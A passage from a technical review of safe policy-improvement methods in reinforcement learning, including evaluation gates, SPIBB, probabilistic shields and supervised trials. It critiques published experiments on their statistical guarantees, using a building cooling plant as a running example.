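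More often the band will be far too wide. If real and simulated daily totals vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 15, their differences have a standard deviation of 21. A 95% band then extends about 42 in each direction, and more data does not narrow it, because single days remain just as variable. With α = 0.1 and a baseline of 100, few candidates would pass. Having many state variables also weakens the guarantee, because the possible loss of coverage includes a factor of the pooling radius raised to the power −3d/2, where d is the number of state variables. With the plant's 50 measurements and a radius of 0.5, that factor is about 4 × 10²².

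Mandyam and colleagues also introduce DR-PPI, which estimates the average value over all starting states and is therefore closer to what a gate needs:

1. It splits the recorded trajectories into two halves and trains a generative model on the first.
2. It simulates the candidate with this model and averages the returns.
3. For each trajectory in the second half, it takes the importance-weighted return and subtracts the average simulated return from the same starting state. The mean of these differences is a correction, which it adds to the simulated average.
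4. It swaps the halves, repeats the calculation, and averages the two results. The spread of the simulated returns and the corrections gives the width of the interval.

They report that their methods consistently covered the true values in simulations of inventory, robots and healthcare. DR-PPI adds the simulated returns once and subtracts them once, so they cancel on average. This leaves an importance-sampling estimate from the real trajectories, with less noise from differences in starting states. A wrong model therefore does not bias the result, but the estimate is again subject to the variance of importance weights over a long episode.

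The proof assumes that the behaviour policies are known, the weights are bounded, and the candidate takes no action that the behaviour policy never takes. The last assumption rules out most candidates if the baseline is deterministic. The proof guarantees correct coverage only as the amount of data grows without limit. Mandyam and colleagues sometimes cap large weights, which adds bias that their theory does not cover. If the learner has already trained the candidate on both halves of the data, splitting the data does not make the test independent of the training.

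### Bounds that hold on every day

A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one for each amount of data, built so that, with a chosen probability, every interval contains the true value. An operator can check it every night and stop at any time without raising the error rate. The usual construction needs observations whose expected value, given all earlier data, equals the quantity of interest, and a limit on how extreme those observations can be. Importance-weighted returns meet the first requirement for a fixed candidate if the program weights each trajectory against the policy that produced it, even when earlier results determined that policy. FQE estimates don't meet it, because each new day's data changes the whole regression.

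The candidate policy must also be fixed before the evaluation data are collected. A policy the learner proposes tonight depends on data from all the earlier days, so only days from tomorrow onwards provide fresh evidence. The operator would have to freeze the policy and wait while the baseline collects data, and with 288 steps per day, the importance weights would make the wait far too long.

A confidence sequence is more useful for policies that have already run. However a policy was chosen, its expected reward on the day it runs is its value, so the rewards received give a lower bound on the summed values without any evaluator. If daily totals have a standard deviation of 15, the total over 100 days has a standard deviation of 150. The margin for a single check is about 300, or 3 a day, and a confidence sequence needs a somewhat larger one. An evaluator that overrates every policy by 10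 would add 1,000 to the recorded budget over those 100 days. If this bound replaced the old estimates, only tonight's candidate would depend on the neural network, so a shared bias would enter the sum once instead of building up.

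## What the experiments with neural networks show

Daoudi and colleagues tested their deep-learning method in three simulated control problems. The gate prevented the large early losses that an ordinary learner had in the easiest problem, but it worked less reliably in the two harder ones. They ran each experiment only three times, so the results show that the method can work but not how often it fails.

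### CartPole, Cheetah and Hopper

In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright and earns one point for every step until the pole falls. Conservative DQN, which tests each candidate with FQE and a bootstrap, used a network with one hidden layer of 64 units. Daoudi and colleagues took the baseline from a training run that they stopped midway to convergence.

Ordinary DQN fell far below the conservative condition at the start. The gated agent performed much like the baseline during this phase and still reached the maximum reward in the end. Daoudi and colleagues conclude that the loss in performance is small compared with the gain in safety.

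CartPole is an easy test for the evaluator. The baseline has to push both ways to balance the pole, so its data contain both possible actions, and no action is untried as the pump speed of 10% was. The state also includes everything that affects the future, so resampling single transitions probably does less harm than it would in a chiller plant.

However, the gate's discounted values can understate a loss. If γ is 0.99, a policy that balances the pole for 200 steps has a discounted value of 87, and one that lasts only 100 steps has a value of 63. The second policy earns half as many points, but its discounted value is only 27% lower, so a gate with α = 0.3 would allow it indefinitely.

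Cheetah is a simulated robot that runs on two legs, and Hopper is one that hops on one leg. The agent sets the force at each joint, so the actions are real numbers. Daoudi and colleagues used Conservative Ensemble SAC with five evaluators and α = 0.2, and again took the baseline from the middle of a training run. The gate subtracted five standard deviations from each estimate in Cheetah but only one in Hopper, where the learner needed more exploration to converge.

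They report that the agent acted safely "most of the time". The conservative condition is stricter because it must hold after every episode. Even the pessimistic estimates were too high, so they needed the tightening factor α_r to get a completely conservative agent. This is direct evidence that disagreement within an ensemble can understate the error.

### What three runs can establish

If each training run has a probability p of violating the condition at least once, the chance that three runs all avoid a violation is (1 − p)³, which equals 5% when p is 0.63. Three runs without a violation would therefore put a 95% upper confidence limit of 63% on p. Ten such runs would lower the limit to 26%, and 59 would lower it to 5%.

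Averaging can also hide violations. If two runs finish 20 points above the minimum permitted total and one finishes 30 points below it, the average is about 3 points above the minimum. Daoudi and colleagues plot averages over the three runs, so a single run may have fallen below the minimum even where the curve stays above it.

Daoudi and colleagues could choose a different λ, and so a looser gate, for Hopper because they knew how much exploration the learner needed there, which an operator would not know in advance. The researchers also did not release their code, and they did not report the value of α_r or, for CartPole, the values of α and δ. Another team could therefore build a similar agent but could not repeat the experiments exactly.

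The baseline's data may explain part of the good results. Daoudi and colleagues note that their baselines were safe and informative, and that good data helped the learner converge faster. This speedup can hide how much the gate slows learning. If rejected candidates delay learning by 100 episodes and good starting data save 80, the measured delay is only 20.

### Three comparisons that would separate the causes

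Training an ordinary learner with the same baseline data in its replay memory would isolate the effect of the data. If this learner also avoided the early losses, the gate would account for little of that benefit. If it learned much faster than the gated agent, the difference would measure how much the gate slows learning.

Measuring the effect of the evaluator's errors requires a different comparison. In a simulator, the researchers can run each candidate a thousand times before the test and use the average return in the gate instead of the FQE estimate. This gate would almost never violate the condition, so any further violations by the FQE gate would come from bad estimates. The comparison would also show how often FQE blocked a policy that should have run.

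It also matters whether the gate picks the right candidates, because running the baseline often enough keeps the average high without any test. Suppose the baseline is worth 100, the candidates early in training average 50, and the gate lets one in four of them run. A program that let one in four run at random would average

0.75 · 100 + 0.25 · 50 = 87.5

With α = 0.2 the floor is 80, so on average even this program would meet the condition. A fair comparison would match the gate's fallback rate at each stage of training, since a gate rejects most candidates early on. Daoudi and colleagues report none of these comparisons, although they could have run all three in the simulators they used.

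### A driving planner with and without a gate

Hu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability*, come closer to comparing the same learner with and without a gate. Their planner uses the update rule of proximal policy optimization (PPO), which discourages large changes to a policy in one update. They add the test from High-Confidence Policy Improvement, using importance sampling and the BCa bootstrap to compute a lower bound on a candidate policy's return. The candidate replaces the current policy only if this bound, at 90% confidence, exceeds the current policy's estimated return. They compare this planner with ordinary PPO and a rule-based planner in traffic simulation.

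The learner starts with random network weights and no trusted baseline, and the standard rises each time a candidate policy passes. In tests of everyday motorway driving, a rule-based planner takes over whenever the learned policy, with or without the gate, performs worse than the rules.

Hu and colleagues also tested two emergencies, one where a truck 15 metres ahead cuts into the car's lane and one where a vehicle 10 metres ahead brakes hard. The success rate is the share of 100 test episodes without a collision.

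| Situation | Return compared with PPO | Success rate compared with PPO | Success rate compared with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck cuts in | 44.7% higher | 20 points higher | 73 points higher |
| Vehicle brakes | 108.2% higher | Equal | 100 points higher |
| Motorway driving | 64.4% higher | 21 points higher | 10 points higher |

PPO's performance fluctuated during training, while the gated planner improved steadily. Hu and colleagues also tried confidence levels of 70%, 80% and 90%. As expected, a stricter level made improvement steadier, but the planner changed its policy less often and needed more data for each change.

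Hu and colleagues describe the improvement as monotonic, meaning that no new policy is worse than the last. They report neither a violation rate nor the number of training runs, so the evidence cannot support that claim. At 90% confidence, each test may pass a bad candidate up to 10% of the time even if the bound works as intended. Like the Daedalus algorithm, their program keeps its test data until a candidate passes, so the risk of passing a bad one grows with every repeated test.

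A more basic problem is that Hu and colleagues scale returns from −1 to 1, whereas High-Confidence Policy Improvement uses returns between 0 and 1. Suppose the current policy averages −0.4, and a candidate differs from it so much that nearly every recorded drive gets a weight close to zero. The candidate's estimated return is then close to zero, and so is its lower bound, because the weighted returns hardly vary. That bound is higher than −0.4, so the candidate passes, however badly it drives. PPO's small updates make such candidates less likely, but scaling returns from 0 to 1 would remove this error.

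The gated planner may also have used more data than its learning curves show. In each round it collects 39 drives, trains on 13 and keeps 26 for testing, but the program's step counter includes only a third of the steps. If the curves use this counter, the planner took three times as many steps as they show.

A higher return sometimes came with less cautious driving. In the emergencies, the learned planner drove more aggressively than the rules, with worse scores for comfort and risk but fewer collisions. In congested traffic it overtook six vehicles in 15 seconds. The gate tests the total return, so it can accept extra risk if the gain in speed is large enough.

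PPO is close to the missing ungated comparison, but it collects and reuses data differently from the gated planner. Some of the gated planner's advantage may also come simply from keeping a good policy when later updates would make it worse. Hu and colleagues could check this by saving PPO's policies during training and comparing the best one with the gated planner's final policy.

### Lower bounds checked against true values

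*Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning* (Radi, Hanna and colleagues, 2022) examines when to replace an existing controller with a learned policy. The learner never acts during training. It receives batches of data from a controller whose rules it does not know, trains on part of each batch, and uses the rest to compute a lower bound on its policy's value. The policy is ready once this bound exceeds the controller's average return. Radi, Hanna and colleagues compared the lower bounds with true values.

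The experiments used Mountain Car with shortened episodes and a half-trained controller that took a random action 30% of the time. Each of the ten batches contained 300 trajectories, 20 for training and 280 for testing. Each test used fresh data. The researchers ran each policy for 1,000 episodes to find its true value.

Radi and colleagues trained policies with three methods. Behavioural cloning imitates the controller, so at best it performs equally well. Double DQN is a version of DQN designed to reduce overestimation, and batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) avoids actions that are rare in the data. The researchers combined each method with three evaluators and bootstrapped whole trajectories to compute a 95% lower bound.

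Double DQN and BCQ learned policies that outperformed the controller. A learned model of the environment and a weighted doubly robust estimator both detected these improvements. For double DQN, they did so by the fourth batch, after 1,200 trajectories in total. Weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trajectories, never detected an improvement in ten batches. A gate using that estimator would have kept the old controller throughout, which would have prevented violations but also any improvement.

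Abdelwahed, Hanna and Taylor (2024), in *Conservative Evaluation of Offline Policy Learning*, extended this work to Pendulum, where the agent swings up a pendulum by applying a continuous force. Each batch contained 100 trajectories for training and 400 for testing. The table gives the lower bounds' average error relative to the true values over 40 runs. The two tasks have different reward scales, so errors can be compared only within a task.

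| Evaluator | Mountain Car, cloning | Mountain Car, double DQN | Pendulum, cloning | Pendulum, BCQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted importance sampling | 28.7 | 49.0 | 268.5 | 602.5 |
| Learned model | 22.7 | 7.9 | 33.5 | 25.0 |
| Weighted doubly robust | 17.6 | 6.2 | 161.1 | 307.1 |

Importance sampling did best with cloning, which stays close to the recorded behaviour. The learned model had much smaller errors in Pendulum, but its task in both environments was easier than it would be in a real plant. In Mountain Car it had to predict only the next state, because the program could calculate the reward and the end of the episode exactly. In Pendulum every episode had the same length, so the model had to predict only the next state and the reward.

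Abdelwahed and colleagues report that the lower bounds exceeded the true values no more often than the permitted 5%. They describe this as guaranteed, but also acknowledge that the bootstrap gives no guarantee for a finite amount of data. Even 40 runs without an error would leave a 95% upper confidence limit of about 7% on the error rate. The result is encouraging for these two tasks, especially since the test data were fresh, but it does not establish a 5% error rate elsewhere.

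The safety tests slowed learning mostly by using up data. In Mountain Car, 93% of the trajectories went to testing, so the learner had trained on only 80 after four batches. A cooling plant that supplies one trajectory a day would need more than three years to collect four such batches. Trane's deterministic rules would also not give the evaluator the information about alternatives that the controller's frequent random actions provided.

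Abdelwahed and colleagues also applied the method to real records of intensive-care patients with sepsis, a dangerous response to infection that can cause organ failure. They trained a BCQ policy on 70% of the records and evaluated it on the other 30%. The evaluators gave conflicting answers:

- With importance sampling, the average estimate slightly exceeded the value of the recorded treatments, but the lower bound did not.
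- With the learned model, the lower bound did not detect any improvement over time.
- With the weighted doubly robust estimator, both the average estimate and the lower bound eventually exceeded the value of the recorded treatments.

A gate would therefore have accepted or rejected the same policy depending on the evaluator. The policy was never used to treat patients, so nobody knows which estimate was right, and no violation rate could be measured. Abdelwahed and colleagues suggest that the doubly robust estimator can give better estimates here, but the records cannot confirm this. They also used the same test records for all 20 evaluations because the data set was too small to split further, so the multiple comparisons problem applies here too.

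### Limits for individual patients

In simulations of sepsis and HIV treatment, Xu and colleagues tested their limit on the reward deficit within each episode. Their algorithm returns to a cautious baseline when the deficit grows too large, instead of testing whole policies.

The sepsis experiment used tables, not neural networks. Its simulator, which earlier researchers had built from intensive-care records, divides patients into 750 states. Each action combines one of five doses of intravenous fluid with one of five doses of a drug that raises blood pressure. The learner started with 500 randomly generated episodes, then treated 50,000 simulated patients for up to 20 steps each. Xu and colleagues averaged results over at least four trials for each exploration budget.

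The learner's regret flattened at about the same rate as that of ordinary UCBVI and CUCBVI, the conservative version that limits total losses. With larger budgets, its regret came closer to theirs. The learner usually stayed within the deficit limit, while the other two exceeded the limit much more often. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CUCBVI, which was not designed to protect each patient separately, but it shows that a limit on total losses does not protect individual patients.

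Xu and colleagues interpret each violation as a failed treatment or an adverse outcome for a patient. This interpretation is too strong because the limit concerns expected reward. A patient can survive a treatment that exceeds the limit or die after receiving the best known treatment.

Their theorem guarantees that, with high probability, no patient's deficit will exceed the limit. The occasional violations probably occurred because the experiments used narrower confidence margins than the proof requires. With rewards scaled between 0 and 1, the formula in the proof gives a margin of about 11 even after a million observations of the same action in the same state. The algorithm returns control once the estimated deficit exceeds half the budget, which here was at most 0.06. With the proven margins, it could try only one exploratory action per patient and could hardly learn about as fast as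 UCBVI.

The experiments use neural networks in the HIV simulator, where six continuous measurements describe a patient. Every five days for 1,000 days, the learner decides whether to give each of two types of drug. The reward depends on immune cells, the amount of virus and side effects. The algorithm gets its pessimistic values from conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers estimates for unfamiliar actions, and its optimistic values from deep Q-learning with an added bonus. Because exact states do not recur, the algorithm resumes exploration when it reaches a similar state.

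Xu and colleagues gave the learner 10,000 initial random samples, trained it for 1,000 episodes, and averaged the results over at least nine trials. They report far fewer violations than with ordinary deep Q-learning, with almost no loss of reward. The table gives each method's highest discounted return.

| Method | Highest return, in millions |
|---|---|
| Limited exploration, budget 40 | 3.84 ± 0.04 |
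| Limited exploration, budget 60 | 3.72 ± 0.09 |
| Limited exploration, budget 100 | 3.78 ± 0.03 |
| CQL alone | 3.75 ± 0.09 |
| Ordinary deep Q-learning | 3.82 ± 0.04 |

The returns do not rise with the budget, and most of the differences are small compared with the uncertainty. Xu and colleagues say their method improves on CQL, but it did slightly worse than CQL with a budget of 60. The highest return also doesn't reflect how quickly a method learns, since a method that reaches 3.8 million in episode 50 gets the same score as one that takes until episode 900.

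CQL alone never breaks the limit, because it follows the cautious baseline throughout. It still performed within about 2% of ordinary deep Q-learning. Extra exploration therefore could not improve performance much in this task, and restricting it could not do much harm. The harm was easier to see in a small inventory simulation, which again used tables. The algorithm returned to the baseline so often at first that its regret rose steadily, and it only later began to converge at a rate similar to UCBVI's.

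## Other ways to keep a new policy above the baseline

The gate accepts or rejects a whole policy. If a candidate for the cooling plant makes well-supported changes on mild days and unsupported ones on hot days, the gate must accept both or reject both. Some methods avoid this by restricting which parts of the baseline the learner may change. Others test a policy once on a fixed record and keep the baseline if the test fails. An operator can also run the candidate briefly under supervision and measure its return.

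### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) introduced SPIBB, which learns a policy from a fixed dataset. "Bootstrapping" here means relying on the baseline, not resampling. If an action occurs fewer than N∧ times in a given state, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action. The remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated Q-value among those that occur at least N∧ times in that state.

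Suppose a simplified plant can run one, two or three chillers on a hot afternoon, the baseline chooses at random, and N∧ is 10:

| Chillers | Recorded trials | Baseline's probability | Estimated Q | SPIBB's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100 | 0.75 | 50 | 0 |
| Two | 25 | 0.20 | 56 | 0.95 |
| Three | 4 | 0.05 | 70 | 0.05 |

An ordinary learner would always run three chillers, based on four trials. SPIBB moves the 0.75 probability from running one chiller to running two and leaves the probability of running three unchanged. By these estimates, the baseline earns 52.2 from this state and the new policy earns 56.7, a gain of 4.5. If three chillers are really worth 20, the ordinary learner would earn 20, the baseline 49.7 and the new policy 54.2. The new policy's gain over the baseline is still 4.5 because both run three chillers equally often.

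A variant lets the learner lower the probability of a rare action but not raise it. It has no proof of safety, since four unlucky trials can make a good action look bad, but it was usually safer than the original in Laroche and colleagues' experiments. A reasonable baseline tends to avoid bad actions, so the actions it rarely takes are often worth dropping. When a random policy collected the data, the original did slightly better.

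Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on a five-by-five grid, drawing 100,000 random data sets for each setting. A learner that treated estimates from the data as exact beat the baseline on average but fairly often produced a disastrous policy. This happened even with large data sets, because some actions still occurred only once or twice. The variant of SPIBB stayed above the baseline even when performance was averaged over only the worst 1% of runs. High-Confidence Policy Improvement was nearly safe but stayed further from the best policy. The researchers set its δ to 0.9, the best-performing value they found, which is a very weak safety requirement if δ has its usual meaning of the allowed probability of failure.

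In randomly generated problems, SPIBB's benefit depended on how good the baseline was. With a poor baseline, SPIBB was too cautious when data were scarce, and ordinary learning was safe and performed better. When the baseline was very good, only the SPIBB algorithms avoided large losses in the worst 1% of runs. A plant that engineers have tuned for years is closer to the second case.

### What the guarantee costs in data

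SPIBB comes with a theorem for problems with finitely many states. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy falls short of the baseline by at most

4V_max / (1 − γ) · √[ (2/N∧) · ln(2 · S · A · 2^S / δ) ]

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, γ is the discount factor and V_max is the largest absolute value a policy can have. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, worked out what this means for Wet Chicken, a small test problem in which a boat tries to stay close to a waterfall without going over. It has 25 states and five actions, and the baseline is worth about 30. To limit the loss to 8 with δ = 0.05, they put N∧ at about 1.8 million, though their formula gives about 2.1 million. The cooling plant would need almost 20 years to reach the larger figure, even if it took the same action in the same state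 every time.

In practice, researchers set N∧ between about 3 and 20. Scholl and colleagues chose N∧ = 7 for its performance in Wet Chicken. At that value, the theorem's bound on the loss is about 4,300, or about 100 times the value of the best policy (43). The good results therefore come from the copying rule, which performs far better than the theorem guarantees.

### SPIBB with a neural network

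Counts don't work for real-valued measurements, so SPIBB-DQN replaces them with a *pseudo-count*. To find it for a given state and action, the program goes through all recorded transitions with the same action and adds up

max(0, 1 − distance between the two states)

Three recorded states at distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.4 contribute 0.8, 0.5 and 0, which gives a pseudo-count of 1.3. SPIBB-DQN then trains like DQN except for the target. DQN's target uses the highest Q in the next state, while SPIBB-DQN's uses the average Q there, weighted by the restricted policy's action probabilities. In the hot-afternoon example, the target uses 0.05 · 70 + 0.95 · 56 = 56.7 instead of 70, so the doubtful estimate of 70 has little influence on the values of earlier states.

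Laroche and colleagues tried this on a simulated helicopter with nine actions, using 10,000 to 30,000 recorded transitions and 300 runs per setting. Ordinary DQN, trained on the same data, performed much worse than the baseline, and its worst 10% of runs got the lowest possible score. SPIBB-DQN beat the baseline on average when N∧ was at least 1, and also in the worst 10% of runs when N∧ was at least 8.

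The experiment used a task in which the distance between states is meaningful. In the cooling plant, two states that differ by only 0.2 in each of 50 measurements are 1.4 apart, so neither adds anything to the other's pseudo-count. The learner would treat almost every action as rare and copy the baseline everywhere. Rescaling the measurements would help, but the scale would then determine how cautious the learner is, and the theorem doesn't cover how to choose it.

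A deterministic baseline is a more basic problem for SPIBB. Under Trane's rules, every alternative action has a count of zero and a baseline probability of zero, so SPIBB has to reproduce the rules exactly. Scholl and colleagues had the same problem in Wet Chicken, so they made their baseline act at random 10% of the time.

### A softer limit and a faulty proof

Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced the all-or-nothing threshold with an allowance for each state. The new policy π must satisfy

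Σ e(s, a) · |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε

where the sum runs over the actions and the uncertainty e shrinks with the square root of the number of trials. If e is simply one over that square root, the three actions on the hot afternoon have uncertainties of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. Moving a share m of probability from one chiller to three costs 0.6m, so with ε = 0.06 the learner can raise the probability of three chillers from 0.05 to 0.15. If that action turns out to be worth 20, the plant loses 3 by the change. In experiments this soft version did better than SPIBB both on average and in the worst runs.

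Nadjahi and colleagues claimed a proof of safety, but it assumes that the uncertainty about the next state and action is, on average, less than 1/γ times the uncertainty about the current ones. Scholl and colleagues found a simple counterexample. Suppose an action is taken 100 times and leads equally often to four different states, each with one action. Each of those actions has only 25 trials, so the uncertainty doubles, while 1/γ is only 1.05 for γ = 0.95. Such branching is common, and in randomly generated problems they found no baseline and data set that satisfied the assumption for any discount factor above 0.6.

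This leaves the algorithm without a proof, though it may still be safe in practice. Scholl and colleagues repaired the proof by also requiring the new policy, in every state, to favour actions whose recorded returns were at least as high on average as those of the baseline's own choices. The loss is then at most εG_max/(1 − γ), where G_max is the largest absolute return.

In a test on Wet Chicken, the repaired version guaranteed a value of at least 21.5, which is below the baseline's 29.5. After a million recorded steps, the worst 1% of runs averaged 32.1, or 35.4 with a sharper inequality of the same form as the truncated bound in High-Confidence Policy Improvement. A cooling plant would need nine and a half years to record that many steps. The proof also assumes that returns are independent, but returns measured from successive steps of one long trajectory overlap heavily.

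Scholl and colleagues also compared methods that restrict the policy with methods that lower the estimated value of uncertain actions. Lowering values tended to give better average results, but restricting the policy usually did better in the worst 1% of runs, especially with little data. The gate also lowers values, which is some reason to expect it to do poorly in rare bad cases.

### Adding a shield against unsafe states

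All these methods protect reward, so SPIBB, like the gate, would accept an efficient policy that lets the offices overheat. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a *shield*, a filter that removes dangerous actions before the learner chooses among the rest. The operator supplies a list of unsafe states, a list of target states, and a map of which transitions are possible. The program then takes these steps:

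1. It estimates the probability of each transition from the record and puts a confidence interval around it.
2. For each action, it computes the worst-case probability, within those intervals, of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state, assuming the safest actions afterwards.
3. It removes every action for which this probability is not above 1 − θ, where θ is the risk the operator accepts.
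4. It removes the same actions from the baseline, spreads their probability over the allowed ones, and runs SPIBB with this shielded baseline.

The promised improvement is now relative to the shielded baseline, so the new policy can earn less than the original rules did if they earned part of their reward by using risky settings.

With high probability, every action that passes the shield leaves the agent a sufficiently safe way to continue. This guarantee does not limit the risk of the whole policy, because the shield does not count risks already taken. Suppose an action leads to an unsafe state 10% of the time and otherwise changes nothing, and a completely safe alternative is available. With θ = 0.2, the shield allows the risky action because the agent could switch to the safe one afterwards. But a policy that takes the risky action ten times in a row has a 65% chance of ending in an unsafe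 state.

The intervals also take a lot of data to narrow. On an eight-by-eight grid with four actions and three possible next squares for each, an interval is still ±0.22 after 100 trials of an action. When no action meets the threshold, the program allows the ones that come closest, which keeps it running but gives up the guarantee.

Across four simulated problems, with 1,000 runs each, the shield mostly improved results when data were scarce. In the largest, a version of Pac-Man with about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average run without a shield. Galesloot and colleagues use tables throughout, so a plant's real-valued measurements would first need to be grouped into a coarse list of states.

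### Small steps

Some widely used algorithms limit how much a policy can change in one update. Conservative policy iteration, which Kakade and Langford introduced in 2002, estimates the benefit of a change precisely enough to make an improvement likely. Laroche and colleagues note that the learner must be able to restart the environment in states it chooses to do this. A chiller plant can't be restarted that way. Trust region policy optimization and PPO drop that requirement and keep each new policy close to the previous one.

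Keeping each policy close to the previous one gives little protection over many updates. If each update lowers performance by 1%, the policy falls below 90% of the baseline after 11 updates. When the dataset is fixed, these small steps end at the same policy that an unrestricted learner would have found. Nadjahi and colleagues point out that measuring closeness from the fixed baseline instead would be too conservative, because the limit would be equally tight for actions tried four times and actions tried four thousand times.

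### Testing one decision at a time

Testing on recorded data is much easier if each episode consists of a single decision. For example, an advertiser either shows a customer an offer or doesn't, and that choice doesn't affect the next customer. The importance weight is then one ratio instead of a product of 288 ratios. If the logging policy gave each option a probability of at least 0.1, no weight can exceed 10.

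*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies such problems with two options. The learner may abstain for some people and leave their decisions to the baseline. It finds the policy with the highest estimated value, collects all policies with estimates nearly as high, and considers abstaining wherever one of them disagrees with the first. It then uses a second part of the data to choose which of these disagreements to abstain on. In that calculation, each abstention earns the average of the two options plus a small bonus p, so a larger p produces a more cautious policy.

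To improve on the baseline safely, the program tries a list of bonuses in order, starting with the smallest, which produces the boldest policy. It fills the gaps in each policy with the baseline's choices and tests the result on separate data. The first policy whose lower bound on the *difference* from the baseline is above zero replaces the baseline, which stays in place if no policy passes. With five bonuses and δ = 0.05, each test uses an error rate of 1% to account for the repeated tests.

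Abstention also reduces noise when the gate tests the difference between the new policy and the baseline. Where the new policy abstains, it copies the baseline, so the difference is zero and adds no noise. If the policy abstains for 80% of people, and the noise per person is the same for the rest, the standard error falls by more than half. Daoudi and colleagues bound the candidate and the baseline separately, so their gate doesn't have this benefit.

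Sawarni and colleagues compared their method with two versions of High-Confidence Policy Improvement on synthetic data, in over 2,000 runs at δ = 0.05. Their method returned a policy worse than the baseline in at most 5% of runs. With 1,000 or more people in the data, it found larger improvements than the alternatives, and found them more often. With 500 or fewer, testing the policy with the highest estimate worked better. The method's lower bound, like the t-test, is approximate for finite data.

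The cooling plant would fit this framework only if the operator chose once a day between two operating plans and little heat carried over from one day to the next.

### Training on the lower bound itself

Kang, Koutsopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Hi-CoLA*, return to problems with many steps. They control buses that follow a fixed route but may detour to pick up passengers who have requested a ride. Hi-CoLA builds the safety calculation into training:

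1. It makes many slightly altered copies of the current policy and discards those whose action probabilities differ too much from the original.
2. It computes the truncated lower bound for each remaining copy from the recorded trajectories.
3. It trains a neural network to predict the bound from the policy's parameters.
4. It adjusts the policy to raise the predicted bound, and stops when the policy has moved too far from the original.

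The new policy then runs and collects data for the next round. A network helps because the exact bound is slow to compute and is a poor guide for improving the policy, since small policy changes don't affect trajectories whose weighted returns exceed the cap.

In simulation, the worst 5% of results for Kang and colleagues' method averaged 63.5 passengers an hour, compared with 57.1 for the original policy. Conservative Q-learning, which has no safety test, reached 62.0, and Daedalus, the repeated version of High-Confidence Policy Improvement, reached only 57.5. Kang and colleagues also simulated a real bus route in Chicago, where performance rose steadily during training.

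The Hi-CoLA paper describes the improvement as guaranteed, but a bound that a network predicts is not a confidence bound. The search favours policies whose bounds the network overestimates, and it uses the same trajectories throughout. The paper describes neither a theorem that covers these errors nor a test of the final policy on fresh data. Computing the truncated bound for that policy on held-back trajectories would provide that test. Hi-CoLA would then be a new way of finding candidates for High-Confidence Policy Improvement, and it would have the same difficulty with long episodes.

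### Running the candidate under supervision

The operator can also test the candidate directly, without an evaluator, by running it for a trial period with an engineer ready to take over and computing a lower bound from the rewards it earns. Suppose daily rewards have a standard deviation of 15 and the floor is 90. The candidate passes if its average reward minus 1.645 standard errors, an approximate 95% lower bound, is at least 90. The table shows how long the trial must last for a good candidate to have a 90% chance of passing.

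| Candidate's true value | Days needed |
|---|---|
| 100 | 20 |
| 95 | 78 |
| 92 | 482 |

The length of the episode, the size of the network and the candidate's distance from past behaviour don't matter. In the advertising simulator where High-Confidence Policy Improvement needed 2 million trajectories to confirm an improvement, a direct test of this kind would need about 8,500 visitors if clicks have a standard deviation of 0.3. Part of the reduction comes from assuming the average is normally distributed, but most comes from avoiding importance weights.

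Rarer failures take more episodes to rule out. To show with 95% confidence that a candidate fails in fewer than 1% of episodes, an operator needs 299 episodes without a failure. For a threshold of 0.1%, the operator needs 2,995. If one failure occurs during the trial, the 1% threshold requires about 470 episodes in total.

The drawback is that the plant has to run an untested policy. If a candidate's value were 60, its average after three days would probably be too low for a value of 90 to be plausible. Those three days would fall 90 short of the floor in total, which nine days of the baseline would offset if α = 0.1. Direct trials can therefore satisfy the conservative condition without any estimate from a neural network, provided the operator limits their length in advance.

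Supervision also affects what the trial measures. If the engineer steps in whenever the building gets too warm, the rewards result from both the candidate's actions and the engineer's, and the result does not apply once the engineer leaves. The result also does not carry over to a new version of the policy. DQN and SAC change their policies after almost every episode, so an operator would have to freeze a version for each trial, which is practical for a few releases a year but not for continuous learning.

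### Choosing and combining the safeguards

SPIBB suits an operator who has one record, a baseline that already varies its actions, and no chance to correct a mistake soon. Laroche and colleagues give the examples of software on many devices that nobody can update quickly and crops whose results take years to appear. A budget from earlier episodes helps little in these cases, because a single decision determines the outcome for a long time.

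A gate is preferable when learning continues, the same owner bears the losses and receives the gains, and the best actions may be ones the baseline rarely or never takes. SPIBB tries a rare action only as often as the baseline does. In the example with three chillers, it would need about 120 more hot afternoons to reach ten trials, whereas a gate lets the learner use its budget to try the action the next day. If the baseline is deterministic, SPIBB can't change anything, so the difference is even greater.

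SPIBB-DQN and the gate can work together, since the gate accepts candidates from any learner. Candidates from SPIBB-DQN would contain few actions missing from the record, so the evaluator would extrapolate less often. In the pump example, the learner could not propose a speed of 10%, so the false estimate of 120 would never arise. The learner would also explore less, but the operator could lower N∧ as the budget grows. This would keep the learner close to the baseline at first and allow trials further from it once the budget can cover them. None of these papers tests that combination, and the evaluator could still be wrong about those later trials.

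A shield would complement both methods by blocking settings that overheat the offices, however much they save. A supervised trial is worthwhile for a policy meant to replace the rules permanently, because it is the only one of these tests whose result does not depend on how the policy's actions compare with those in the record.
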